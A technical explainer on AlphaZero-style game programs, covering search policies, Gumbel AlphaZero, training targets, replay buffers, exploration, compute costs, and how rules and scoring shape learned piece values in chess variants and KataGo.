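A policy based on visit counts can have a lower expected value than the prior even when every evaluation is correct. After the first simulation in the example, only A has been visited, so the search policy gives it a probability of 1. A is worth 0, which is less than the prior's 0.08. If the program treats unvisited moves as losses, as some versions do, the first eight simulations all go to A, so the policy hasn't improved after eight simulations.

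Grill and colleagues give several reasons why visit counts work badly in short searches. When a simulation finds a strong continuation, the move's estimated value q changes at once, but its share of the visits catches up only after many more simulations. The shares are also coarse. With five simulations, for example, every probability is a multiple of 0.2. A move that the search never visits gets a target probability of zero whatever its prior was, so the network learns to avoid it even though nothing has shown it to be bad.

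The number of simulations needed depends on the number of legal moves. If the exact solution stayed fixed during the search, no move's share could differ from it by more than (k − 1) / (k + N), where k is the number of legal moves and N is the number of simulations. With 800 simulations, this bound is 0.0025 for three moves and 0.24 for the 250 or so legal moves in a Go position. The Go figure is a worst case, and a good prior concentrates the search on far fewer moves.

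Grill's group tested the exact solution in a scaled-down version of MuZero, using it in place of visit counts to choose actions, guide the search and set the network's training target. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, the modified program scored much higher than the original with five simulations per move. Their scores were similar from about 24 simulations upwards. At five simulations, most of the gain came from the better training target. At 50, most of it came from guiding the search, probably because positions deep in the tree still had few visits.

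The group had tuned the program's settings for the original version, so the comparison did not favour their own version. However, they tested it on video games and simulated robots, and the results may differ for board games.

### Gumbel AlphaZero and its guarantee

In 2022, Ivo Danihelka and colleagues at DeepMind introduced Gumbel AlphaZero, which guarantees that even a very short search does not lower the expected value, provided that the search's values are exact. At the root, the program adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each move's prior. Picking the move with the highest total is then equivalent to drawing a move at random from the prior.

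The program searches several of the moves with the highest totals. It then adds to each total a term that rises with the move's q, and plays the move with the highest result. If the added term changes the choice, the new move's q is at least as high as that of the move it replaces. On average, the program therefore chooses at least as well as the prior would, even with only one visit per candidate.

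The training target also changes. Oren and colleagues describe it as

new probability of a ∝ P(a) · exp(q(a) / η)

where ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller η makes the policy follow q more closely, and η shrinks as the most visited move collects visits. For moves that the search has not visited, the program fills in a general estimate of the position's value. In the case where A took all eight visits and returned 0, a fill-in value slightly above 0 would shift a little probability from A to B and C. The visit counts would instead have given A all of it.

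The guarantee covers the harm from too few visits, but not the harm in the wrong-value example, where Gumbel AlphaZero would also move probability towards B.

### Allowing for uncertain values

Oren and colleagues try to reduce the damage from evaluation errors by letting the size of each change depend on how reliable the move's value is. They work with the advantage of a move, which is its q minus the average q under the prior. Their update is

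new probability of a ∝ P(a) · exp(advantage(a) / η(a))

η(a) = β · (1 + σ²(a) / τ²)

Here σ²(a) is the estimated variance of the error in the move's advantage, τ² is the variance of the true advantages, and β sets how cautious the update is overall. If the error variance equals τ², the exponent is half what it would be for an exact value. In the tree search, the group assumes that the error variance of a move's value is inversely proportional to its visits. Gumbel AlphaZero uses one η for the whole position, so a value estimated from one visit has as much influence as one estimated from a hundred.

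They trained both versions on 9 × 9 Go, with five runs of each. The new update was on average 108 Elo points stronger than standard Gumbel AlphaZero, enough to win about 65 percent of games. They also gave the network an extra output that predicts a value for each move, so that unvisited moves no longer share one fill-in value. With this output the lead grew to 277 points, or about 83 percent of games. The same output made the standard version weaker, which suggests that the extra predictions are useful only if the program allows for their errors.

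For chess, the group compared search methods using fixed networks. The new update with the additional output was the strongest method at every search length tested, in both chess and 9 × 9 Go, and it also beat AlphaZero's original selection rule. These results come from a single group, using a small Go board and limited training, so they are weak evidence about programs at AlphaGo Zero's level.

The method also assumes that errors are random and average zero, but every visit to B returns the same wrong value, +0.4. Because the estimated variance falls with each visit, the update would follow this mistake more closely as the search went on.

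### Averaging and minimax

In the three-move example, the average value that the search passes up the tree is 0.175 after eight simulations and 0.36 after 800. Minimax would pass up 0.4, the value of the best move, as soon as it had evaluated all three. The search's value therefore starts close to the prior-weighted average and approaches the minimax value as visits concentrate on the best move.

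Silver and colleagues argue that averaging tends to cancel a network's errors, while minimax carries the largest of them to the root. How much averaging helps depends on whether the errors are independent. In the earlier example with 30 equal positions they were, so the average was typically off by only 0.02, while the maximum was too high by 0.2. If half of the variance instead comes from an error that all 30 positions share, the average is typically off by 0.07, not much better than a single evaluation, and the maximum is too high by about 0.14. Shared errors are likely because positions in the same part of a tree have most of their pieces in common.

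Minimax also gives some protection against evaluation errors. If the evaluation overrates a position for White, the error reaches the root only if Black has no better move at any turn leading to that position. Chess programs add quiescence search, which plays out pending captures and checks before applying the evaluation, because evaluations are least accurate in the middle of an exchange.

Silver and colleagues did not test their explanation by running the same network under both Monte Carlo tree search and alpha-beta search. They note that alpha-beta programs with neural networks had until then been weaker than those with faster, hand-written evaluations, but the difference in speed alone could explain that. One of the neural-network programs, DeepChess, already played at the level of a strong grandmaster.

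Later versions of Stockfish provide a better test. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network", and they later removed the hand-written evaluation. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update the previous calculation instead of starting again. This makes the network fast enough for alpha-beta search on an ordinary processor. Stockfish became considerably stronger, and it then repeatedly won the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship against Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method.

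These matches show that minimax can work with a neural evaluation at the highest level of computer chess. They do not isolate the effect of the search, because the two programs also differ in network size, training data and hardware. Averaging may still have been important for AlphaZero, whose large network was too slow for the deep alpha-beta search that Stockfish relies on.

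## How search results and game outcomes train the network

During self-play, the program stores a training example for every position in the game. The example consists of the position s, the policy π that the search returned for it, and the outcome z, which the program fills in when the game ends. The outcome is +1 if the player to move in s won and −1 if that player lost, so its sign alternates from one position to the next. AlphaZero also uses 0 for a draw.

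In the three-move position from the earlier sections, the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and after eight simulations the search policy is (0.375, 0.5, 0.125). Suppose the network's value for the position is v = 0.1 and the player to move goes on to win. The program stores the position with this search policy and z = +1. During training, it later draws this example at random along with examples from many other games, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the targets.

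### The loss

Silver and colleagues use the same loss for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c · ‖θ‖²

The sum runs over the legal moves, θ stands for the network's weights, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. The last term, called weight decay, penalises large weights to make the network less likely to fit chance patterns in the training games. In AlphaGo Zero, its coefficient c is 0.0001.

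For the example, the value term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The policy term, with natural logarithms, is

−(0.375 · log 0.5 + 0.5 · log 0.3 + 0.125 · log 0.2) = 0.26 + 0.60 + 0.20 = 1.06

The policy term is smallest when p equals π, but it would still be 0.97 because π spreads its probability over three moves. Training can therefore lower the term by only about 0.09.

The network computes its move probabilities from a raw score for each move. Gradient descent changes each score in proportion to π(a) − p(a), so scores rise for moves that the search visited more than the network predicted and fall for the others. The table shows one exaggerated step, which adds the full difference to each score.

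| Move | Network's probability p | Search policy π | Change in raw score | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.125 | −0.075 | 0.19 |

A real step is much smaller and averages the corrections from 2,048 positions in AlphaGo Zero, or 4,096 in AlphaZero.

The value term pushes v up from 0.1 towards +1. If the player had lost, the term would have been (−1 − 0.1)² = 1.21 and would have pushed v down. If the player wins 60 percent of the games from positions that the network treats like this one, the pushes balance at v = 0.2, the average result. The value term still averages 0.96 there, because no single prediction can match results that vary from game to game.

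The result of the game has no effect on the policy term. Suppose the search prefers move B, but the program samples move A from the search probabilities π, plays it and wins. The policy-gradient training of the 2016 AlphaGo would then make A more likely. AlphaGo Zero's training makes B more likely because the search preferred it, and would do the same after a loss.

### What each target anchors

The program's search produces one training target, the search policy π, using the network's p and v except in finished positions. The other target, the outcome z, comes from the coded rules, and the network's outputs cannot change how those rules score a finished game.

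Training on z ties the value to actual results, but training on π moves the policy toward the search's move probabilities even when the search is wrong. If v overrates the positions after B, the search visits B too often and the network learns to prefer it. The policy term does not correct this error. When games that continue with B end in losses, training lowers v in the positions after B, so later searches visit B less and the policy gives it less probability. The rules of the game therefore affect the policy only indirectly, through the learned value and any finished positions that the search reaches.

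z has limits of its own as an anchor. It records the result under the program's own play, including moves it chose at random for variety, and it covers only positions that arise in self-play, so errors in positions that self-play avoids can persist. Some games also end without a full verdict from the rules. AlphaGo Zero resigns games that look lost, and AlphaZero declares chess and shogi games drawn when they exceed a maximum length.

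### Training on the search's value instead of the result

A search also estimates the value of its starting position by averaging all the evaluations in its tree. A program could train v on this root value instead of z. In the example, the root value is 0.175, so the value term would be only (0.175 − 0.1)² ≈ 0.006.

The root value combines many evaluations and is available before the game ends, whereas a single game result is a very noisy measure of a position. But the root value contains the network's own errors. In the earlier case where B is worth −0.4 and the search keeps returning +0.4, games played from the search policy would average −0.225. The root value would remain at 0.175, and training on it would reinforce the mistake. True results would enter the training data only through simulations that reach finished positions, and would take many rounds of training to affect the values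 of earlier positions.

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes a failure of this kind in an AlphaZero-style chess program. To save computation, an early version stopped games at a maximum length and used the root value of a short search as the result for the whole game. It also left the late positions of very long games out of training and searched them only briefly. The network got little practice at finishing won games, so more games reached the limit and received unreliable labels, which made the network even worse at finishing them. At worst, 27 to 32 percent of games hit the limit, and 36 to 38 percent of new training positions were labeled with a search value instead of a real result.

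Braun then had the program run a full search at the cutoff and put endgame positions back into training. The network recovered, but other settings changed at about the same time, so the contribution of each fix is unknown. A full search produces useful labels. When Braun played out unfinished games at a later stage of training, the search's predictions of the results had a mean squared error of 0.193, compared with 0.388 for a simple piece count. The final version uses the real result whenever a game finishes, and mixes in up to 10 percent of the root value.

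Training on search values can also work as the main method. One example is Athénan, a program that learns the values of positions it meets during self-play. *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games* (Cohen-Solal, 2026) reports that Athénan won 57 gold medals in six years at the Computer Olympiad, a tournament for game programs.

### The full visit distribution or the chosen move

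A simpler policy target would record only the move with the most visits. In the example, this target is (0, 1, 0), which pushes A's probability towards zero even though the search visited A almost as often as B.

Anthony and colleagues compared the two targets in Hex by training one network on each, with the same 100,000 searched positions. The two networks failed to predict the search's top move about equally often, in 47.0 percent of positions with the chosen-move target and 47.7 percent with the full distribution. But the network trained on the full distribution was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to winning about 57 percent of games.

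The likely reason is that the full distribution reflects how much each choice matters. When two moves are about equally good, the search divides its visits between them, and the loss for confusing them is small. Training can therefore concentrate on positions where one move is clearly better. Anthony and colleagues add a reason specific to expert iteration. The next search uses the network's probabilities for every move, including moves the current expert would never play, so the relative sizes of those probabilities need to be accurate.

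### Learning the value from expert or apprentice games

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the Hex program learns to evaluate positions from games that the apprentice finishes without search. Anthony and colleagues estimated that they would need more than 100,000 independent expert games to train a value network without severe overfitting. They also estimated that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation for training as they did.

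Results from the apprentice's games were still useful. The group first trained a policy alone until they had about 550,000 positions, then added a result from an apprentice game to each position and trained a network with both policy and value outputs. They continued training this network for another 7.4 million positions, and it clearly outperformed a policy-only version trained for the same time.

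The Hex program trains on one position from each game, as AlphaGo did in 2016 after its value network had memorised whole games. AlphaGo Zero trains on every position of every game. When Silver and colleagues trained the same kind of network on human games, they avoided memorisation partly by giving the value term of the loss a weight of only 0.01. In self-play the value and policy terms have equal weight, probably because new games keep replacing old ones.

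Using one network for both outputs, instead of two as in the 2016 AlphaGo, also makes the program stronger. The AlphaGo Zero team compared the designs by training several networks on the same fixed set of self-play games and running each with the same search. Combining the outputs added around 600 Elo points, although it slightly reduced the accuracy of move prediction. Silver and colleagues attribute the gain partly to faster computation, but mostly to the shared representation, which has to serve both tasks. Changing to a residual network, which is easier to train when it has many layers, added more than 600 points.

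### Deciding which network plays the next games

A newly trained network may be weaker than its predecessor, and its games would then be worse training data. AlphaGo Zero therefore matches the new network against the best one so far after every 1,000 training steps. They play 400 games, with 1,600 simulations per move, and the new network generates the next self-play games only if it wins more than 55 percent.

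Two equally strong networks would produce such a score only about 2 percent of the time, so the test filters out most lucky results. It also rejects many real improvements. A network 35 Elo points stronger has an expected score of 55 percent, so it fails about half the time. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run had 700,000 training steps, so testing every candidate would take 280,000 games, a modest number compared with the 4.9 million games of self-play.

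AlphaZero has no such test and always generates games with the latest weights. The Hex group also left it out, because it would have taken too much computation relative to their training and they saw no need for it. The loop can therefore work without the test, but we can't tell from these projects whether the test helps, since none of them compared training with and without it while holding everything else fixed.

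Braun publishes routine updates without testing them but requires matches before switching to a larger network. An earlier version switched once the larger network's training loss was low enough. The larger network had extra training on the same stored positions, so it predicted them better, but it was about 270 Elo points weaker in play.

### The replay buffer

The network trains on examples from a replay buffer, which stores recent positions. AlphaGo Zero samples uniformly from its latest 500,000 games. Each iteration of self-play adds 25,000 games, so the buffer covers 20 iterations. A larger buffer has more varied examples, but the older ones come from weaker searches.

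Anthony and colleagues compared three ways of building the training dataset for Hex. The batch version ran three rounds, each with 243,000 new expert moves, and discarded the earlier data each time. A second version added 24,300 moves per round and trained on the latest 243,000. A third kept all the data and grew the dataset by 10 percent each round. The two versions with frequent updates were much stronger than the batch version because each improvement to the network reached the expert sooner. Keeping all the data seemed slightly better than keeping only the latest moves.

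Braun starts with a small buffer of 600,000 positions, so that new games quickly displace the poor early ones, and lets it grow towards 20 million. Training also samples positions more often if the search changed the network's move probabilities a lot. Some of those changes are search noise, so 30 percent of the samples are still chosen uniformly.

### Exploration in self-play

The program's own games determine which positions the network learns about. If the network and the search agreed on a poor opening move, the program could keep playing it and never collect evidence about the alternatives. AlphaGo Zero therefore adds random noise to the priors at the root of each search:

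P(a) = 0.75 · p(a) + 0.25 · η(a)

η is a random set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03, which puts most of the weight on a few moves. In the earlier example of a move with a prior of 0.001, the search would need about 71,000 visits to the position before trying it. If the noise gives that move a fifth of its weight, the prior rises to about 0.05, and the search tries the move after about 28 visits.

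The noise affects which moves the search examines, but the search still visits a bad move less often once the replies to it lower its Q. The extra visits count towards π, so some of the noise enters the training target. Braun's program also forces a few visits to neglected moves, and removes those visits from the target unless the search came to prefer the move. AlphaZero scales the noise to the number of legal moves, with a parameter of 0.3 in chess, 0.15 in shogi and 0.03 in Go. Silver and colleagues changed no other setting to suit each game's rules.

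For the first 30 moves of a training game, AlphaGo Zero picks each move with probability proportional to its visits. After that, it always plays the most visited move. Early in a game, it would play A in the three-move position 37.5 percent of the time, even though the search ranks B higher. The game results therefore partly reflect moves that the search ranked second.

Resignation saves computation, since a lost game of Go can continue for many moves. But if the program resigns a game it could have won, it records a false result and never plays the moves that would have corrected it. AlphaGo Zero plays 10 percent of its games to the end regardless, and uses them to set a resignation threshold that keeps such errors below 5 percent. Braun's program does this with 20 percent of its games and targets an error rate of at most 2.5 percent, with an allowance for sampling error.

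The apprentice can also generate the positions used for training. Anthony's group first trained a Hex network on 100,000 positions from games played by a search. They then let the network play, had the search choose a move in positions the network reached, and added three batches of 100,000 of these positions to the training data. The network gained 120 Elo points. Part of the gain must come from having four times as much data, but the new positions were also closer to those the network reaches when it plays.

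### Restarting from selected positions

AlphaZero starts every training game from the opening position, so it uses much of its computation replaying openings it already handles well. In 2023, Alexandre Trudeau and Michael Bowling introduced Go-Exploit, which starts some games from positions saved during earlier games or searches. It picks among the saved positions with equal probability. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* that Go-Exploit learned faster than AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9 × 9 Go, but that its advantage shrank as training went on. They suggest that the network can learn from almost any position early in training, but from only a few later on.

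Tsai and colleagues instead restart from positions that the program misjudged. They define the regret of a position as the average of (V − z)² from that position to the end of the game, where V is the search's value for the move it played. If V was +0.5 for a player throughout a game that the player lost (z = −1), the regret is (0.5 + 1)² = 2.25.

Regret is hard for a network to predict directly because most positions have a regret close to zero, and a position's regret falls once the program has practised it. The group added one output that ranks positions by regret and another that estimates the amount. After each game, the highest-ranked position from the game and its search trees becomes a candidate for a buffer of 100 positions. Half of all training games start from a position in this buffer, chosen with probability proportional to the tenth power of its regret, so a position with twice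 the regret of another is about a thousand times as likely to be chosen.

The table shows the regret-guided version's final lead in Elo points. Training used 200 simulations per move, and each experiment was run twice.

| Game | Lead over AlphaZero | Lead over Go-Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 Go | 76 | 96 |
| 10 × 10 Othello | 70 | 50 |
| 11 × 11 Hex | 84 | 122 |

The group also continued training a strong 9 × 9 Go network that had already taken about 1,060 GPU-hours. The network initially won 69.3 percent of its games against a network of the same size from KataGo, one of the strongest open-source Go programs. After roughly 100 more GPU-hours, the regret-guided version won 78.2 percent, compared with 70.2 percent for ordinary AlphaZero training and 69.2 percent for Go-Exploit. The last two changes were within the margin of error.

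These comparisons use equal numbers of training positions, not equal computing time. With the small networks in the table, the regret-guided method took 25 percent longer per iteration, so its advantage at equal time would be smaller. With the larger Go network, the overhead was only about 3 percent. Go-Exploit's ranking is also uncertain. It did worse than AlphaZero in Go and Hex when both played a fixed AlphaZero opponent, but better against outside programs in both games.

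### How training stalls

Earlier research had suggested that self-play might cycle, with each new player learning to beat the last one but forgetting how to handle older styles. Silver and colleagues report no such oscillation in AlphaGo Zero, and the five Hex runs also improved steadily. Anthony and colleagues attribute this to the search, which considers several replies to each move it recommends, so its plans are less likely to depend on the current opponent's habits.

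Training can still slow down if the search adds too little to the network's policy. Braun tried to save computation by searching less in positions where a learned predictor indicated that search would change little. With nearly the same total computation, the search policies were closer on average to those of a much deeper search. Yet training fell 60 to 100 Elo points behind ordinary training. One possible explanation is that short searches in easy positions mostly reproduce the network's own policy, so the network gets accurate targets but learns nothing new from them.

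Software faults can also break the loop. Braun's program converts the trained network into a faster format before each round of self-play. A bug in this step changed the network's predictions while the software reported success, so the searches used a different policy from the one training had produced. Comparing the two networks on a set of test positions revealed the fault.

Even a training run that is working well eventually levels off. Near the end of Braun's project, the average rating in the second half of a nine-hour stretch of training was only 3 Elo points higher than in the first half. Braun suggests that larger networks, longer searches and fresher or more varied data might restart progress, but has not tested these with equal compute.

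### Results in Hex

Anthony and colleagues compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, the policy-gradient method used in the 2016 AlphaGo. Both methods started from the same network, trained to imitate a plain tree search, and neither used a value network. Across five runs of each, expert iteration learned stronger policies and did so faster, measured by the number of network evaluations.

Later networks playing without search beat earlier experts that used search. This is direct evidence that the network learns what the search finds, and that the improved expert then gives the network more to learn.

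The group then played their final program, with search, against MoHex 1.0. Versions of MoHex had won every Computer Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009, with the help of hand-written code that proves some moves inferior and removes them from the search. Expert iteration won 75.3 percent of games when both programs ran 10,000 simulations per move, and 59.3 percent when MoHex ran 100,000. It won 55.6 percent when MoHex had four seconds per move, over six times as long as expert iteration took.

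MoHex 1.0 was the latest version the group could obtain, but MoHex 2.0 is about 250 Elo points stronger on an 11 × 11 board, so they claim only that their program is competitive with the best Hex programs. All their games were on a 9 × 9 board, which is smaller than tournament boards. Their program was still improving when they stopped training it.

### AlphaGo Zero's two runs

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted about three days and used a network of 20 residual blocks, each a small group of layers. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 under the time limits of the Lee Sedol match. It ran on 4 TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

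The second run again started from random weights, this time with a 40-block network. It lasted about 40 days and generated 29 million games. The resulting program had a tournament rating of 5,185, compared with 4,858 for AlphaGo Master, 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and 3,144 for the version that beat Fan Hui.

To find out what self-play contributed, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games from an internet Go server. This network played better at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours. The human-trained network remained better at predicting professionals' moves, so predicting human moves and choosing winning ones are different skills.

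The two networks differed in more than the source of their games. Human records contain only the move played in each position, so the human-trained network learned from single moves, while AlphaGo Zero learned from the search's full visit distributions. AlphaGo Zero's targets also improved as its search did, while the human games stayed the same. The result is evidence that the whole loop works better than imitating a fixed set of games, but it doesn't isolate the value of avoiding human data.

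AlphaGo Zero learned some parts of Go in an unusual order. After three hours of training it focused on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it had learned about influence, territory and which groups of stones can survive. It found standard human corner sequences and later chose previously unknown variations over them. It learned ladders only much later, although they are among the first things people learn about Go.

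In a ladder, one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group, and the other keeps extending it in a zigzag that may cross the whole board. The outcome can depend on a single stone in the far corner. A person can learn the pattern once and follow it mentally, but AlphaGo Zero's search has to follow the line move by move, and it will do so only if the network already gives each move a high enough prior. This may explain the delay in learning ladders, since early in training neither the search nor the network would have had a reliable ladder result to pass to the other.

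### AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go

Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, using 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 64 newer TPUs to update the weights. They trained each network for 700,000 steps. The last row of the table gives the full results of the 100-game matches.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
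| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Program overtaken during training | Stockfish, after 4 hours | Elmo, in under 2 hours | AlphaGo Lee, after 8 hours |
| Opponent in the final match | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

The chess result corresponds to a lead of only about 100 Elo points because so many games were drawn. AlphaZero had the white pieces in 25 of its 28 wins. It also beat Stockfish overall in matches starting from each of the 12 most popular human openings, so its success did not depend on steering games into openings it chose. The match conditions were not ideal for Stockfish, which ran 64 threads with only 1 GB of memory for storing positions.

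The three runs are stronger evidence that the method generalizes than of the exact size of its lead. Chess and shogi lack Go's symmetry, have pieces that act across the whole board, and allow draws, yet the same loop worked in all three games with almost no adjustment.

### What training costs

AlphaZero's short training times required a great deal of hardware. Generating the games on 5,000 TPUs took about 45,000 TPU-hours for chess and 170,000 for Go. For the version of AlphaZero that DeepMind published in 2018, Tsai and colleagues give a figure of roughly 1.5 million TPU-hours for Go.

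KataGo later learned Go with considerably less computation by changing the search, the training and the network. It learns from the final score as well as from who won. It plays most moves after a short search and runs a full search for a random minority, taking policy targets only from the full searches. The short searches make games finish sooner, so KataGo collects more results for the same computation.

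Braun tried using short searches for some moves in chess but abandoned the method. The short searches used 43 percent of the planned search effort without producing policy targets. Extra game results were also less useful because chess games are shorter than Go games and the network was already learning to estimate value well. The final program gives every recorded move the same amount of search, which rose from 300 to 600 simulations during the run.

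That run started from random weights and generated 3.25 million games in two and a half days on a single machine with eight consumer graphics cards. Renting the machine cost $43.20, not counting the experiments that went into designing the run. With 100,000 simulations per move, which Braun estimates take under five seconds, the program reached a rating of about 3,250, roughly 400 points below the top of the scale used. That scale comes from matches against Stockfish 13 limited to a fixed number of positions per move, so the rating isn't comparable with AlphaZero's.

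## Who determines what the evaluation values

Stockfish 8, the version that AlphaZero played in 2017, had explicit numbers for what a bishop is worth and how dangerous an exposed king is. Anyone who disagreed with its evaluation could find the number responsible and change it. Nobody who trained AlphaZero wrote down such numbers, so changing its evaluation requires changing something else and training the network again.

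### The hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8

Silver and colleagues describe Stockfish 8's evaluation as a weighted sum of features:

v(s) = w₁ · φ₁(s) + w₂ · φ₂(s) + …

Each φ measures a feature a chess player would recognise, and each w is the weight given to that feature. The features include material (with separate values for the middlegame and the endgame), the squares the pieces stand on, mobility, trapped pieces, pawn structure, king safety and possession of both bishops. The developers set the weights partly by hand and partly with automatic tuning.

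Suppose one side is a pawn ahead (+1.0) and has more mobile pieces (+0.3) but an exposed king (−0.6). The sum is +0.7. A developer who thinks the program exposes its king too often can double the weight on king safety, and the same position then scores +0.1. The code could also print every term separately for White and Black, so a user could see why a position got its score.

According to Stockfish's August 2020 announcement, *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, experts wrote the chess concepts into the code, then tested and tuned them on fishtest, the project's system for running test games. In one later version, a knight's attack on the enemy king had a weight of 76 and a queen's only 14, which looks more like the result of tuning than of chess judgement. Game results therefore already influenced how much each feature counted, but people chose the features and could read and overrule the weights.

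### The rules of the game

AlphaZero's designers had no such terms to edit. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they supplied: the rules, an encoding of positions and moves that fits the board's grid, the typical number of legal moves (which scales the exploration noise) and a maximum game length. They also chose the score for each result and the settings for search and training.

*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) provides the best evidence on what the rules control. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues worked with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik to train AlphaZero from scratch on nine altered versions of chess, using the same settings for each. Each trained program then played itself in 10,000 games at one second per move and 1,000 games at one minute per move.

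To estimate piece values, the team fitted a simple formula to the fast games. It predicts the result from the difference in piece counts alone:

g(s) = tanh(w₀ + w₁ · pawns + w₂ · knights + w₃ · bishops + w₄ · rooks + w₅ · queens)

Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives each piece's value in pawns. The team derived these values from the association between material and winning in AlphaZero's games, not from the network itself. For ordinary chess, they are close to the traditional values of 3 for knights and bishops, 5 for rooks and 9 for queens, which suggests that the method works.

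| Version | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen | White's score, 1 second | White's score, 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| No castling for 10 moves | 3.14 | 3.40 | 5.37 | 9.85 | 51.0% | 50.4% |
| Pawns move one square only | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 | 51.6% | 50.3% |
| Stalemate wins | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 | 53.0% | 51.1% |
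| Players may capture their own pieces | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| Pawns may move back | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 | 51.1% | 50.1% |
| Semi-torpedo: double pawn moves from the second and third ranks | 2.72 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 8.3 | 53.6% | 50.9% |
| Torpedo: double pawn moves from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 | 56.8% | 54.0% |
| Pawns may move sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 | 52.8% | 50.5% |

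The largest changes came from the rules that made pawns more mobile. When pawns can move sideways, a knight is worth less than two pawns. AlphaZero often exchanged a knight or bishop for two pawns under this rule, though nobody had edited a piece value.

Draw rates also differed between versions. At both speeds, the four versions with the fewest draws were torpedo, semi-torpedo, no castling and winning by stalemate. The versions in which pawns move one square or may move back had the most draws. Longer thinking time produced more draws in every version, so some decisive games reflect mistakes in positions that are hard to play.

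The policy also adapted to the rules. The network gave opening with the queen's pawn (1. d4) a probability of 38 percent in ordinary chess and 66 percent in torpedo chess. In no-castling chess, AlphaZero stopped playing the Berlin Defence, its favourite reply to 1. e4 in ordinary chess, because White's main continuation in that line is to castle.

The comparison assumes that the ten programs are about equally strong at their own games. Tomašev and colleagues think this is reasonable because the rule changes are small, but they had no outside opponents to test it against. There is also little human play for comparison. In the first no-castling tournament, in Chennai in January 2020, 89 percent of games were decisive, which agrees with AlphaZero's ranking but is only one event.

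The starting position is also a rule. In WallGo, a board game from a 2025 Netflix series, two players move stones and build walls on a 7 × 7 grid to enclose territory. Chen, Arjonilla and colleagues (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style program on the game in *WallZero*. The first player won 53.6 percent of self-play games that began with an empty board and 50.4 percent of those that began with four stones in place, as on the show. The network trained on the empty board gave almost no probability to the squares where the show puts those stones, so self-play alone would hardly ever have reached the more balanced opening.

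### The score of each result

Go has no draws under its usual rules, and AlphaGo Zero maximised the probability of winning. AlphaZero maximised the expected result, with a draw worth 0.

Suppose one move leads to a certain draw, and another wins 40 percent of the time, draws 10 percent and loses 50 percent. The second move has an expected result of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so AlphaZero should take the draw. A program that maximised only its probability of winning would gamble. If a draw is worth d, the gamble is better when

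0.4 + 0.1 · d − 0.5 > d

which holds for any d below about −0.11. A small change to one number in the scoring therefore reverses the choice in this position, and over a whole training run it would change which positions the network learns to rate highly.

The usual search works only if the score remains zero-sum. If a draw is worth −0.5 to White, it must be worth +0.5 to Black, because the backup step only flips the sign of each evaluation. Armageddon chess, in which a draw counts as a win for Black, meets this condition, but a rule that penalized both players for a draw would not.

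Counting stalemate as a win changes the scoring but not the legal moves. It lowered the rook's value from 5.63 pawns to 4.76. One likely reason is that a single extra pawn wins more endgames when the defender can no longer draw by stalemate, so pawns are worth more relative to the other pieces.

AlphaZero's score also doesn't depend on how quickly it wins. A win in 200 moves scores the same as a win in 30, and Tomašev and colleagues saw the effects in its games. When the rules allowed players to capture their own pieces, AlphaZero occasionally took its own queen in a position it was winning anyway. When stalemate counted as a win, 37.2 percent of decisive games ended in stalemate, partly because AlphaZero often stalemated an opponent it could have checkmated. A designer who wanted quick wins would have to include speed in the score.

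### Points in KataGo

Go players care about the size of a win, particularly when they use a program to review their games. A program that maximises only its chance of winning has no reason to care about points once the result is safe. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, added points to KataGo's objective for use in game analysis and handicap play. If the game ends with a lead of x points, its utility is

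u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, b is the width of the board and c controls how much points matter. Wu set c to 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 afterwards. Before each search, the program sets x₀ to the network's average prediction of the final margin.

With c at 0.4, the points term stays between −0.4 and +0.4, so any win is worth more than any loss. But the program may still risk a loss for a larger margin. Suppose the expected result is a 10-point win on a 19 × 19 board, so x₀ = 10. A move that guarantees this result has a utility of 1. Another move wins by 20 points if it succeeds, for a utility of 1.12, and loses by 1 point if it fails, for −1.13. The second move has the higher expected utility if its chance of failure is below about 5.5 percent. Under AlphaGo Zero's objective, the first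 move would be better however small that chance was.

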